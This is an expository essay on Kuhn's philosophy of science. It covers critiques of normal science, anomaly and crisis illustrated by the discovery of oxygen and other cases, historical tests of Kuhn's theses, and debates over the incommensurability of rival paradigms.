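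Popper thought some dogmatism was necessary, because scientists who gave up a theory at the first sign of trouble would never find out how strong it was. But he opposed the rule of a single dogma over a whole field for long periods. John Watkins, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, compared the normal scientist to a theologian who is certain that the Bible contains no contradictions and sets out to reconcile two passages that seem to conflict. Lakatos also charged Kuhn with falling back on irrationalism.

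These critics asked both whether most research is like this and whether it should be. Feyerabend complained that Kuhn had mixed the two questions so that he could recommend normal science while seeming only to describe it. Kuhn replied that he meant both to describe it and to recommend it. He argued that if scientists behave in certain ways, this behaviour is essential to the success of science, and no other behaviour would serve as well, then people who want to improve scientific knowledge should behave in those ways.

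### Is most research like this?

Popper doubted that many of the scientists historians remember were normal in Kuhn's sense. His example was Charles Darwin, who was hardly a revolutionary during the voyage of the *Beagle* but was already occupied with new and fundamental problems. This is weak evidence against Kuhn's claim, which was about most research, because historians tend to remember people for unusual work.

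Masterman, who worked in the computer sciences, said that anyone who tried to do research would find the existence of normal science "crashingly obvious". The historian L. Pearce Williams replied that nobody knew whether it existed. No sociologist had surveyed what scientists were doing, and published papers can mislead. Michael Faraday's papers on electricity from the 1830s look like model puzzle-solving, but his diary and letters show that he had been testing fundamental ideas about matter and force since 1821. Williams also had a case that was awkward for Popper, since researchers in spectroscopy between 1870 and 1900 mapped the spectra of the elements with increasing precision and refuted very little. He concluded, in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, that neither Kuhn nor Popper had enough evidence.

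Kuhn's claim that a mature field normally has only one paradigm is weaker. Popper pointed out that supporters of continuous and atomic theories of matter had been arguing fruitfully since antiquity. Feyerabend found three incompatible paradigms in nineteenth-century physics: mechanics, a theory of heat that made no assumptions about atoms, and the electrodynamics of Faraday and Maxwell. Kuhn could reply that these belonged to separate communities, since he allowed a science to contain several largely independent traditions. But the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory led to Einstein's special theory of relativity, so the traditions cannot have been as independent as this reply requires. Feyerabend admitted that most physicists may have ignored such conflicts and carried on with their "tiny puzzles". If so, Kuhn may have been right about what most scientists do and wrong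 to place normal science and competition between theories in separate periods.

### Could a new paradigm come out of it?

Watkins argued that normal science as Kuhn described it could never lead to a revolution. He attributed three claims to Kuhn: that a paradigm monopolises a scientist's thinking, that a new paradigm is incompatible with the old one, and that a scientist spends little or no time without a paradigm. It follows that anyone who changes paradigm must do so suddenly. The first person to change must also invent the new paradigm suddenly, because he could not have worked on it while the old one monopolised his thinking.

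Kuhn had written that a new paradigm sometimes comes to someone all at once in the middle of the night. Watkins found this hard to believe. The inverse-square law was an important part of Newton's theory, and the French physicist Pierre Duhem had traced its development back through Hooke, Kepler and Copernicus to Aristotle. If new paradigms take years to develop, some scientists must be thinking heretical thoughts during normal science.

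This is a good argument against the idea that a paradigm makes everyone in a field closed-minded. It does not show that normal science is impossible, because most of a community can solve puzzles while a few members explore something else. Kuhn allowed for this in his reply, where he said he was explaining the behaviour of groups. He added that scientists with the same values will still decide differently when the right choice is unclear, which lets the group spread its risk.

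Feyerabend argued that scientists need rival theories even to recognise some anomalies. His example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of small particles suspended in a liquid. Physicists now regard this motion as a violation of the second law of thermodynamics in its strict form, but according to Feyerabend they could not have used it to refute the law until they had the rival kinetic theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules.

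Kuhn had said that theories are never refuted without an alternative, and that anomalies are present throughout the life of a paradigm. Feyerabend asked why, in that case, scientists should wait for a crisis before inventing alternatives. He also defended persistence, because a theory may overcome its difficulties as it develops, and the experiments that seem to refute it may be wrong. Dayton Miller, for example, repeated the Michelson-Morley experiment on the speed of light and got results that conflicted with relativity, and it took about 25 years to explain them. Feyerabend concluded that scientists should hold on to theories that are in trouble and develop rivals to them at the same time.

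### Should scientists work this way?

Popper and Kuhn disagreed less on this question than they seemed to. According to Watkins, Popper's motto for science was "Revolution in permanence!" Kuhn replied that permanent revolution is as impossible as a square circle, since people have to live with a framework and explore it before they can break out of it. Popper agreed that scientists need a framework, but he thought they could break out of it at any time if they tried. Their remaining disagreement was about strategy. Popper wanted scientists to look for faults and alternatives all the time, while Kuhn wanted them to save this for special occasions, partly because he believed commitment to a tradition is itself a source of novelty.

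Kuhn's evidence came from fields in which people constantly criticise fundamentals, such as philosophy, art and, before the middle of the eighteenth century, chemistry and electrical research. These fields had not made the steady progress of a mature science, which shows that constant criticism is not enough for progress. To show that criticism holds back a field that already has a successful theory, Kuhn would have needed to compare mature sciences that tolerated rival theories to different degrees. Feyerabend's examples from nineteenth-century physics suggest that such tolerance can help.

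Feyerabend also worried about how people were using Kuhn's book. Some social scientists had told him they now knew how to turn their field into a science by restricting criticism, settling on one theory and making restless colleagues conform. Kuhn said they had misunderstood him. He offered no method for making a field mature, and did not think its members could do so by requiring agreement on fundamentals. He wrote that Popper's critical strategy is the best one available until a field has a theory good enough to guide detailed research.

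## Anomaly, crisis and revolution

Normal science as Kuhn described it does not aim at new kinds of fact or theory, yet the sciences keep producing both. He tried to explain why in the *Structure* chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*. To notice that something has gone wrong, researchers need to know precisely what to expect, and they need special apparatus, which they build mainly to measure expected effects. The more precise a paradigm is (in the wide sense), the more easily its followers can detect an anomaly. Kuhn thought their reluctance to give up the paradigm was useful too, because it keeps them from dropping their work for every odd result.

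But expectations can also hide an anomaly. Kuhn illustrated this with a 1949 experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people playing cards, including trick cards such as a red six of spades. Schindler reports in *Kuhn on Scientific Discovery* that people needed about 28 milliseconds to identify a normal card and 114 to identify a trick one. Of the 28 subjects, 27 mistook a trick card for a normal one at some point. With longer exposures, people began to feel that something was wrong, and 16 of them became confused. One could no longer say what a spade looked like. Even at the longest exposure, people misidentified more than a tenth of the trick cards. Kuhn thought scientific discovery follows the same course, though he left open whether the experiment was more than a metaphor. It is safer to treat it as a metaphor, because the subjects had at most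 a second to look at a card, whereas chemists had years to examine a gas.

### Priestley's gas and Lavoisier's

The gas was oxygen, an example Kuhn returned to throughout the book. Its discovery was part of the chemical revolution, in which chemists gave up the phlogiston theory for the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory of combustion.

Chemists had good reasons to believe in phlogiston. Kuhn pointed out that it explained why some bodies burn (they are rich in it) and why metals have more in common with one another than their ores do (every metal contains it).

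Several chemists produced oxygen in the early 1770s. Carl Wilhelm Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, was probably the first, but he published too late to influence the others. In 1774 Priestley heated red oxide of mercury as part of a long survey of the "airs" that solids give off. He identified the gas as nitrous oxide, which he already knew. In 1775, after further tests, he decided that it was common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston. Lavoisier took up the same experiment, perhaps after a hint from Priestley, and reported early in 1775 that the gas was ordinary air in a purer form. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, which Priestley never accepted.

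A routine test helped mislead both Priestley and Lavoisier about the new gas. To measure the "goodness" of air, chemists mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measured the gas that remained. The new gas left about as much as they expected from common air, so Priestley and Lavoisier took it for a kind of air. In modern terms, the gas was oxygen, which combines with about twice its volume of nitric oxide to form a product that dissolves in the water. One volume of nitric oxide was therefore far too little to use up two volumes of oxygen. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost all the gas vanished. Kuhn concluded that chemists who trusted the standard proportions had in effect assumed that no gas could behave as oxygen does.

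### Who discovered oxygen, and when?

Kuhn argued that the question of who discovered oxygen, and when, has no clear answer. Leaving Scheele aside, Priestley was the first to collect the gas. But his sample was impure, and if collecting impure oxygen counts as discovering it, then everyone who ever bottled air discovered it. He also misidentified the gas in both 1774 and 1775. Lavoisier's report of 1775 was wrong as well. His account of 1777 is closer to the modern one, but he believed until his death that oxygen gas was a compound of an atomic "principle of acidity" and caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, by which time oxygen had long been a standard chemical substance.

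According to Kuhn, discovering a new sort of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is. If scientists have no theory that leads them to expect it, this takes time, and any exact date for the discovery is arbitrary. He would say only that oxygen was discovered sometime between 1774 and 1777, or shortly afterwards. When scientists already know from theory what to look for, as they did with the missing elements in the periodic table, they can recognise both at once.

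Schindler finds an unstated assumption in this argument, that a discoverer's idea of what was discovered has to be at least partly correct. Kuhn needs this assumption to deny Priestley the discovery, because Priestley did have an idea of what the gas was. But Kuhn never said how correct the idea has to be. The assumption also fits badly with Kuhn's view that successive paradigms lack a common measure, because it judges Priestley's idea by the theory that replaced it. Kuhn's point about dates still holds, since it depends only on chemists having taken several years to work out what the gas was.

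### Why weight became a problem

In "The Response to Crisis", a later chapter of *Structure*, Kuhn asked why only a few of the anomalies that every paradigm faces lead to a crisis. Physicists had long known, for example, that calculations from Newton's theory gave the wrong speed for sound and did not quite match the motion of Mercury, but nobody seriously doubted the theory for either reason. Experiments on heat, done for a different purpose, unexpectedly resolved the discrepancy in the speed of sound. General relativity explained Mercury's motion, but that problem had played no part in the crisis that led to the theory.

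Kuhn doubted that any general rule separates pressing anomalies from the rest, but he described some circumstances that can make an anomaly pressing. It may challenge an explicit and fundamental part of the paradigm. It may hinder a practical goal, as the errors in Ptolemy's astronomy did when people wanted a better calendar. Normal research may also turn a minor nuisance into a serious problem, as it did in chemistry.

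If burning releases phlogiston, a body should weigh less after it has burned. Wood does, but some metals gain weight when roasted. At least a few Islamic chemists had known this, and in the seventeenth century several investigators concluded that a roasted metal takes something from the air. Most chemists of the time thought this conclusion unnecessary. Roasting changes a metal's colour and texture, so it might change its weight too. They also did not always regard weight as a measure of the quantity of matter.

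This view became harder to maintain in the eighteenth century. Chemists used the balance more often and learned to trap the gases that reactions gave off, so they found more and more cases of weight gain. As they absorbed Newton's theory of gravitation, they also came to insist that more weight must mean more matter. They could still save phlogiston, for example by supposing that it had negative weight or that particles of fire entered the metal as the phlogiston left. But by 1772 the problem was prominent enough for the French Academy to hear a paper on it. Before the end of that year, Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the Academy's secretary, recording his view that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere.

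The study of gases also caused problems for the phlogiston theory. Chemists had thought that samples of gas differed only in their impurities until Joseph Black showed in 1756 that "fixed air" (carbon dioxide) consistently differs from ordinary air. Black's successors then found so many gases with so many properties that they could not apply the phlogiston theory consistently. By the early 1770s, Kuhn wrote, there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists working on gases.

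### What scientists do in a crisis

For Kuhn, this spread of versions was a typical effect of crisis. When researchers first attack a stubborn problem, they follow the rules of the paradigm closely. If they fail, they start to modify the paradigm itself. Each modification works up to a point, but no two are quite alike. Eventually researchers disagree about what the paradigm is and question even solutions they used to accept. A few months before Werner Heisenberg's first paper on the new quantum mechanics, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a film comedian and had never heard of physics.

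Kuhn thought that scientists in a crisis also work differently. They push the old rules as far as they can to find out exactly where they fail, try experiments to see what will happen, and propose speculative theories that they can easily abandon. Some turn to philosophy, which scientists mostly avoid during normal science. Because scientists in a crisis concentrate on the area of trouble, they often make discoveries there. Étienne-Louis Malus found that reflection polarises light when he was just starting work for a prize essay on double refraction, a subject that physicists knew was in an unsatisfactory state.

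Some crises end when normal science solves the problem after all. In others, scientists leave the problem to a later generation with better tools. The crises that interested Kuhn most end with a new candidate for a paradigm and a battle over whether to accept it.

### No rejection without a rival

Kuhn found that, in the cases he knew, scientists kept their paradigm even in a crisis until they had a rival to compare it with. Black, Henry Cavendish, Priestley and Scheele all obtained results that the phlogiston theory handled badly, but none of them suggested replacing it. Kuhn also argued that scientists could not do otherwise, because research needs a paradigm to supply its problems. In his view, anyone who rejects one paradigm without adopting another has stopped doing science, and colleagues will fault that person rather than the paradigm.

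This argument protects the claim by making it true by definition. If someone gives up a paradigm because of anomalies alone, Kuhn can reply that this person is no longer a scientist. He seems to have seen the difficulty, because he predicted that his generalisation would come to look like a tautology, much as Newton's second law does to people who accept Newton's theory. The historical claim is more useful because historians could refute it by finding a community that dropped its paradigm and carried on with research without a replacement.

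### How textbooks hide the break

Kuhn blamed rewritten textbooks for making science look cumulative, and they also hide the revolutions themselves. Chemistry textbooks, for example, credited Robert Boyle with defining the chemical element in the seventeenth century. According to Kuhn, Boyle was only paraphrasing a traditional idea in order to argue that elements do not exist. Similarly, students who read that Priestley or Lavoisier discovered oxygen do not learn that chemists had to give up a successful theory to make sense of the gas. Kuhn thought the dispute over who discovered oxygen, which began in the 1780s, was a symptom of the same mistaken image of science.

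Historians can check this explanation by comparing the textbooks with the original papers, as Kuhn did with Boyle. Without that check, it might look like a convenient way to explain away the fact that most scientists see no revolutions in their field's past.

### Where the case strains the model

Lavoisier had the central idea of the chemical revolution before most of the crisis that, on Kuhn's account, should have prompted it. He deposited his note less than a year after the first thorough study of weight changes in the phlogiston theory, and before Priestley's publications had shown how much trouble the chemistry of gases was in. Kuhn admitted this, and noted that Thomas Young had also proposed the wave theory of light at a very early stage of the crisis in optics. He suggested that in such cases a minor breakdown is enough to give someone a new way of looking at the field, and that the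 steps in between must be largely unconscious, which nobody can check. The crisis may better explain why other chemists listened to Lavoisier than why he had the idea.

It is also unclear who was in crisis. Kuhn said that scientists very rarely acknowledge a breakdown, and that a crisis can have its effects without their knowing it. His main evidence for a crisis in chemistry was the number of versions of the phlogiston theory. But chemists still trusted the theory as a working tool, and Priestley defended it all his life.

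Nye (2016), in *Kuhnian and Post-Kuhnian Views on How Science Evolves*, reports that historians now describe the chemical revolution as a long century of small, gradual changes, in which chemists kept using old methods, theories and terms alongside new ones. She adds a twentieth-century example: Linus Pauling and Robert Mulliken developed very different theories of the chemical bond, which turned out to be complementary, so neither had to displace the other. Her evidence counts against a sudden change in what chemists did, but less strongly against the claim that they replaced one theory with an incompatible one, since they did eventually stop believing in phlogiston.

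### One kind of change or two?

Stephen Toulmin, a British philosopher who took part in the 1965 London symposium, doubted that science changes in two distinct ways, normal and revolutionary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that scientists revise earlier ideas far more often and less dramatically than Kuhn supposed, including during normal science. Toulmin compared Kuhn's revolutions to the catastrophes that some early geologists had used to explain breaks in the fossil record. As geologists identified more and smaller catastrophes, these became harder to distinguish from ordinary geological change.

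The career of the American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan supports Toulmin. *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science* (Hull 1993) describes how Morgan's experiments on fruit flies led him to abandon nearly every basic belief that he had designed them to support. He gave up these beliefs painfully, one after another, and reported no sudden conversion. Together, these smaller steps changed his views as much as a revolution would have.

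In *Image and Logic* (1997), the American historian of physics Peter Galison argued that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers have separate traditions, which break at different times. He compared the history of physics to a brick wall, in which the joints in one row do not line up with those in the next. A break in theory can therefore occur while instruments remain stable, and the continuity in instruments helps to hold the science together.

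Kuhn's own examples suggest that Galison was right. Priestley and Lavoisier disagreed about what the new gas was, but they used the same test on it. The discovery of X-rays, by contrast, changed laboratory practice but left theory much as it was, at least for the next decade. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays when he noticed that a screen some distance from his shielded apparatus was glowing. Kuhn acknowledged that no accepted theory ruled out a new form of radiation, but Lord Kelvin at first called X-rays an elaborate hoax. Kuhn thought they were shocking because many laboratories owned similar equipment and must have been producing the rays without knowing it. Physicists had to shield familiar apparatus with lead and repeat earlier work.

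### Revolutions without a crisis

Molecular biology is a harder case for Kuhn. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an important discovery that needed no anomaly. Nobody had expected a double helix, and the structure immediately suggested how cells copy genetic information, since each strand can serve as a template for the other. The discovery opened up a vast amount of new research without first overthrowing an established theory.

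Many biologists had once expected genes to be made of protein, but experiments had weakened that belief before 1953, and it was hardly the basis of a whole research tradition. A defender of Kuhn therefore cannot easily argue that the discovery displaced much. The defender could instead say that the rise of molecular biology was not a revolution in Kuhn's sense, because it replaced no paradigm. That is consistent, but it means that Kuhn's theory leaves out one of the largest changes in modern science. Kuhn's later work accounts for it better. In a 1991 lecture, which Nye quotes, he said that the episodes he had called revolutions were closely linked to the formation of new specialties, which he compared to the formation of new species in biology. Nye counts molecular biology among the hybrid fields that grew up alongside older ones.

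Plate tectonics fits the original model better. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, and most geologists rejected the idea for decades. In the 1960s, geophysicists found matching bands of magnetised rock on either side of the mid-ocean ridges, which suggested that new sea floor forms there and spreads outwards. By about 1970 most geologists had accepted that the continents move. The new view contradicted the old one, and J. Tuzo Wilson, one of its founders, called it a scientific revolution in 1968. Wegener's early failure is compatible with the model, because Kuhn allowed that people sometimes anticipate a new paradigm long before a crisis and are ignored. The crisis itself is harder to find, because much of the decisive evidence came from new surveys of the ocean floor, and many geologists had been working on local problems that did not depend on whether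 continents move.

### *Scrutinizing Science*

Anyone can find cases that suit or embarrass Kuhn, so in the 1980s a group based at Virginia Polytechnic Institute tried to test his claims more systematically. Laudan and colleagues (1986), in *Scientific Change*, broke down the work of Kuhn, Lakatos, Feyerabend, Larry Laudan and others into separate theses. They replaced each author's special terms with neutral ones, so that "paradigm" and "research programme" both became "guiding assumptions". Some of the theses that they took from Kuhn were:

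- Scientists introduce new guiding assumptions only when the adequacy of the old ones is already in question.
- They never reject a set of guiding assumptions unless an alternative is available.
- During a revolution, guiding assumptions change abruptly and totally.
- Scientists often describe recent revolutions as if they had merely added to knowledge.

The group then commissioned historical studies, which appeared as *Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan, Laudan and Laudan, 1988). The cases included the chemical revolution, plate tectonics and the origin of quantum theory. According to McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, the studies tested 32 of the about 250 theses the group had collected.

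The editors concluded that large-scale guiding assumptions exist and matter in the physical sciences, which supports Kuhn's most basic claim. They found no support for the claim that anomalies are unimportant, or for the special weight that Lakatos gave to novel predictions. The result on anomalies only partly contradicts Kuhn, who thought that scientists set most anomalies aside but that a few bring down a paradigm.

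Kuhn had suggested that a few scientists shift first and more follow, until only some elderly holdouts remain. The group turned this into a thesis that the young shift first. In the study of the chemical revolution, the historian C. E. Perrin recorded the ages of 69 chemists in 1785 and the age at which each is first known to have adopted the main parts of the oxygen theory. He concluded that the data did not support the thesis.

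Perrin's study is one of the more convincing in the book because it relies on counts. McAllister objects that nearly all the theses concern correlations, which a researcher can test only by comparing many cases, whereas the project relied mostly on studies of single episodes. Hull similarly points out that one counterexample can refute a universal claim, but most claims about science include a word such as "often" or "usually". Cushing (1989) compared some of the theses with recent theoretical physics and found that such tests may be largely inconclusive. The choice of cases also limits the results. In the seminar handout *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, Perry (2022) notes that the cases all came from the physical sciences and that only one author examined each.

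The neutral wording also distorted some of the claims. Laudan and colleagues attribute to Kuhn the view that guiding assumptions change totally, citing the page of *Structure* on which he defined a revolution. Under that definition, however, a community can replace a paradigm "in whole or in part".

### Small revolutions

Kuhn replied to Toulmin that revolutions are common and usually small. In the 1969 Postscript, he wrote that a revolution need not seem revolutionary to anyone outside a single community of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people. He had already said in 1962 that X-rays brought about a revolution for physicists who worked on radiation or cathode rays, while astronomers could treat them as an addition to knowledge. The Postscript also softened his claim about crises, saying that they usually precede revolutions but are not absolutely required.

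These replies make the theory more plausible but harder to test. Historians can no longer treat the absence of a crisis or wider upheaval as evidence that an episode does not fit. They have to ask whether the change displaced part of the community's paradigm or only a solution reached within it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Kuhn drew that distinction in enough detail. Without that detail, a defender of the theory can decide afterwards that X-rays brought a revolution and the double helix did not.

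Historians could recover some of the lost content by establishing what a community took for granted, for example from its textbooks and examination papers, before they look at how its views changed. Kuhn also listed signs of crisis that do not depend on whether a revolution follows: competing versions of the paradigm, a willingness to try anything, open discontent, an interest in philosophy and arguments over fundamentals. If he was right, these signs should be more common in the years before a revolution than in other periods of the same science. To test this, historians would have to look for them just as carefully in periods when no revolution followed.

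## Incommensurability: can rival paradigms be compared?

When a revolution replaces one paradigm with an incompatible one, it is hard to see how the two can be compared. Kuhn called this difficulty "incommensurability", a term from Greek geometry. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits into each of them a whole number of times. The side and the diagonal of a square have no such unit. Suppose they did, and that the largest one fitted p times into the side and q times into the diagonal, so that p and q had no common factor greater than 1. Pythagoras's theorem gives q² = 2p², so q must be even, say q = 2r. Then p² = 2r², so p is even too, which contradicts the assumption that p and q have no common factor.

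People can still compare the side and diagonal of a square. The diagonal is longer, measuring between 1.41 and 1.42 times the side. Kuhn insisted that the same holds for theories, and that "incommensurable" does not mean "incomparable". Incommensurability and incomparability remain hard to separate, and Sankey (2006), in *Incommensurability*, defines the relation as "incomparability, or limited comparability".

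Kuhn and Feyerabend both applied the word "incommensurable" to successive scientific theories in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Fleck had already used it in the 1920s to contrast medical with scientific thinking, and in a draft of about 1958 Kuhn used it first for successive stages of art. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn recalled that he had used the term more broadly than Feyerabend, who was concerned only with meaning and logic. Kuhn claimed that revolutions change scientists' standards, their perceptions and the meanings of their terms, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

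### Changed standards

By the middle of the seventeenth century, scientists had stopped explaining a stone's fall by its "nature" and wanted explanations in terms of particles that push one another on contact. Molière made fun of the older style with a doctor who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive potency". By the new standard, Newton's gravity was just as bad, because it acted across empty space and he could not say how. Some scientists rejected his theory for that reason, while others, including Newton, looked for a mechanism.

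Scientists relied on Newton's *Principia* even though nobody had found a mechanism for gravity. By about 1750, according to Kuhn, almost all of them had accepted attraction as a basic property of matter. When Coulomb later published his law of electrical attraction, he did not need to supply a mechanism, and the law's resemblance to Newton's counted in its favour. Einstein eventually explained gravitational attraction, which made it respectable again to demand an explanation. Kuhn concluded that the standard for scientific explanation had changed without becoming higher or lower.

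A change of standards can also hide the loss of an explanation. The phlogiston theory explained why metals are so alike, and Lavoisier's chemistry did not. For much of the nineteenth century, chemists did not count a theory's failure to explain the qualities of compounds against it. Philosophers now use the term "Kuhn loss" for a problem that the old paradigm could handle and the new one, at least at first, cannot.

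These cases are good evidence that standards change, but they do not show that the two sides have no standards in common. Huygens, for example, accepted that Newton's inverse-square law fitted the motions of the planets, even though he thought attraction at a distance was absurd.

### The duck-rabbit and different worlds

Kuhn compared a change of paradigm to seeing the duck-rabbit drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit, though its lines stay the same. In his example, an Aristotelian who watched a heavy stone swinging on a chain saw a body struggling to fall to its natural place, while Galileo saw a pendulum, which repeats the same motion. The Aristotelian would therefore have measured how long the stone took to come to rest, and Galileo how long it took to complete one swing.

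Kuhn went further and wrote that supporters of rival paradigms "practice their trades in different worlds", though he admitted he could not explain exactly what he meant. Some readers took this to mean that scientists create the world by choosing a theory. He rejected that interpretation, and in *Structure* he had also written that the world does not change with the paradigm.

The duck-rabbit is an imperfect comparison. People can switch between the two animals at will and can also see the drawing as lines on paper, but Kuhn thought that scientists have no such neutral view of nature. He was unsure whether the drawing, like the trick playing cards, was more than an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his claim that Lavoisier saw oxygen where Priestley saw dephlogisticated air rather stretched. Oxygen is colourless, so neither man could literally see it, and they disagreed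 about what their tests showed. Many of Kuhn's examples make better sense as changes of meaning, the subject of most of his later work on incommensurability.

### "Planet" before and after Copernicus

For astronomers who followed Ptolemy, a planet was a body that wandered against the fixed stars. There were seven: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. For Copernicans, a planet was a body that orbited the Sun, so the Earth was a planet and the Sun and the Moon were not.

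Kuhn argued that the Copernican statement "Planets orbit the Sun" is incoherent in the older vocabulary, in which the Sun is a planet and would have to orbit itself. He thought that giving Ptolemy's astronomers a second word for the Copernican kind would not solve this, because a working vocabulary could not contain both terms. Five bodies would belong to both kinds, while the Sun and the Moon would belong only to the old one and the Earth only to the new one. In his view, each term carries expectations about how its members behave, so astronomers who used both would have conflicting expectations about Mars.

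This shows that both the word's meaning and the things it referred to changed. The two sides could still state their disagreement one body at a time. In the 1580s, Tycho Brahe proposed that Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth. His contemporaries readily understood how this differed from both Ptolemy's system and Copernicus's.

### Newton's mass and Einstein's

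"Mass" is a harder case, because there is no list of objects to compare. In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass m and speed v has momentum mv and kinetic energy ½mv². In Einstein's special theory of relativity, where c is the speed of light, the formulas are

momentum = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

kinetic energy = mc² / √(1 − v²/c²) − mc².

If v is much smaller than c, then 1/√(1 − v²/c²) is very close to 1 + v²/2c². The momentum is then almost exactly mv and the kinetic energy almost exactly ½mv². The Earth moves around the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the two theories' values for its momentum differ by about five parts in a billion. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, Einstein's formula gives a momentum 25 per cent larger than Newton's.

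Kuhn rejected the view that Newton's mechanics survives as a special case of Einstein's. The main argument for that view is that Einstein refuted only the careless claim that Newton's laws hold exactly at all speeds. Kuhn replied that the same argument could save any theory, including the phlogiston theory, if its supporters had applied it only to the phenomena it explained well. He added that scientists who trusted a theory only where others had already tested it could not use it to investigate anything new.

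His other reply concerned the derivation itself. One can start with the laws of relativity, add the condition that (v/c)² is much less than 1, and deduce equations that look exactly like Newton's. But the symbols still stand for Einstein's quantities, because the deduction does not change what they mean. Newton's mass is conserved, whereas Einstein's can be converted into energy. For example, a helium nucleus has about 0.8 per cent less mass than the two protons and two neutrons that make it up, because energy is released when they combine. Turning the equations into Newton's laws requires redefining the symbols, which Kuhn did not count as part of a derivation.

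The low-speed limit therefore explains why Newton's predictions are so accurate, as Kuhn accepted. But algebra cannot show that the two theories describe the same quantity, because that depends on what their symbols refer to. Relativity has two quantities that Newton's word "mass" could refer to: the "rest mass" m, which is the same at all speeds, and the "relativistic mass" m/√(1 − v²/c²), which increases with speed. The American philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that nothing determines which of them Newton's word referred to.

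Kuhn held that the two theories are incompatible. But if "mass" means different things in them, then "mass is always conserved" and "mass is not always conserved" need not contradict each other. He can reply that the theories make conflicting predictions about observations, such as the motion of Mercury, but then both sides must be able to describe those observations in shared terms.

### Sense and reference

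The American philosopher Israel Scheffler made an early reply to Kuhn in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967). He used a distinction that goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege. The argument runs as follows:

1. The sense of a term is the way it presents a thing, and its reference is the thing itself. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in sense, but both refer to Venus.
2. Whether a statement is true depends on what its terms refer to, whatever their senses.
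3. Two theories can give a term different senses and the same reference.
4. A change of sense therefore does not by itself prevent anyone from comparing the theories for truth.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that reference can survive a revolution. The reference of "planet" changed, and Kuhn said the same of "mass". Scheffler's supporters therefore needed an account of how terms keep their reference when theories change.

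In the 1970s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a causal theory of reference. On this theory, people fix what "water" refers to by naming a sample, and the word then applies to anything of the same kind, whatever they believe about it. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different, complicated chemical formula, XYZ. He argued that this liquid is not water, and would not have been water in 1750 either, when nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. If he is right, chemists before and after Lavoisier were talking about the same stuff and disagreeing about its nature.

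In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, a paper he first gave in 1986, Kuhn accepts that the modern definition of gold, the element with atomic number 79, picks out nearly the same samples that people have always called "gold". Water is different because H₂O includes ice and steam, while chemists in 1750 thought of water as essentially liquid and treated solids, liquids and gases as different kinds of substance. To pick out what they called water, a modern chemist has to specify two properties, being H₂O and being liquid. A theory of reference then has to explain which properties are essential and why there are not three or four. Kuhn also thought that visitors to Twin Earth, where the substance that behaves like water has a complicated formula, should report a disaster for chemistry. According to modern theory, a substance with that formula would be too heavy to evaporate at ordinary temperatures, so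 it could not behave like water.

Kuhn was right that a single hidden property does not always determine what a term refers to. But "liquid H₂O" is a modern description of what "water" referred to in 1750, and it may be enough to judge whether an old statement about water was true.

### "Dephlogisticated air"

The simple causal theory also has trouble with terms for things that do not exist. If chemists had introduced "phlogiston" as a name for whatever is responsible for burning, the word might refer to oxygen, even though they thought phlogiston left the burning body.

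The British philosopher Philip Kitcher tried to avoid this problem in a 1978 paper, *Theories, Theorists, and Theoretical Change*, by looking at individual uses of a term. When Priestley reported how he felt after breathing dephlogisticated air, he was referring to the gas he had collected, which was oxygen. When he used the same expression to mean air from which phlogiston had been removed, he referred to nothing, because there is no phlogiston. A modern chemist can therefore say which of Priestley's statements were true without accepting his theory or treating everything he wrote as nonsense.

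Kuhn replied in 1983 that Kitcher's method is interpretation, not translation. If an editor replaced Priestley's expression with "oxygen" in some sentences and "air rich in oxygen" in others, and found no suitable replacement in the rest, readers could not tell why Priestley had used one expression throughout, or how his claims supported one another. This is a good objection to using Kitcher's method to understand Priestley's reasoning. It is much less effective against Kitcher's claim that people can compare the two theories, because to do that they need only know what Priestley was referring to each time.

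### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable scheme?

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language, doubted that the idea of rival conceptual schemes made sense at all. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, pointed out that Kuhn himself describes superseded science very well in "our post-revolutionary idiom". His argument against complete failure of translation has roughly these steps:

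1. People have different conceptual schemes only if they speak languages that cannot be translated into each other.
2. To recognise sounds as speech, we have to attribute detailed beliefs and intentions to the speaker.
3. We cannot attribute such beliefs without translating the speaker's words.
4. We could therefore never have good evidence that something was a language and that none of it could be translated into ours.

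Davidson admitted that the third step needed more support. He also argued that talk of rival schemes assumes some neutral content, such as nature or experience, for the schemes to organise, and that nobody can make this idea intelligible.

Davidson treated partial failure of translation separately. He argued that to work out what people mean, interpreters have to assume that most of what they say is true. Where disagreement remains, the evidence can't settle whether the others have different concepts or only different beliefs. Scientists in Kuhn's "different worlds" might therefore be only "words apart".

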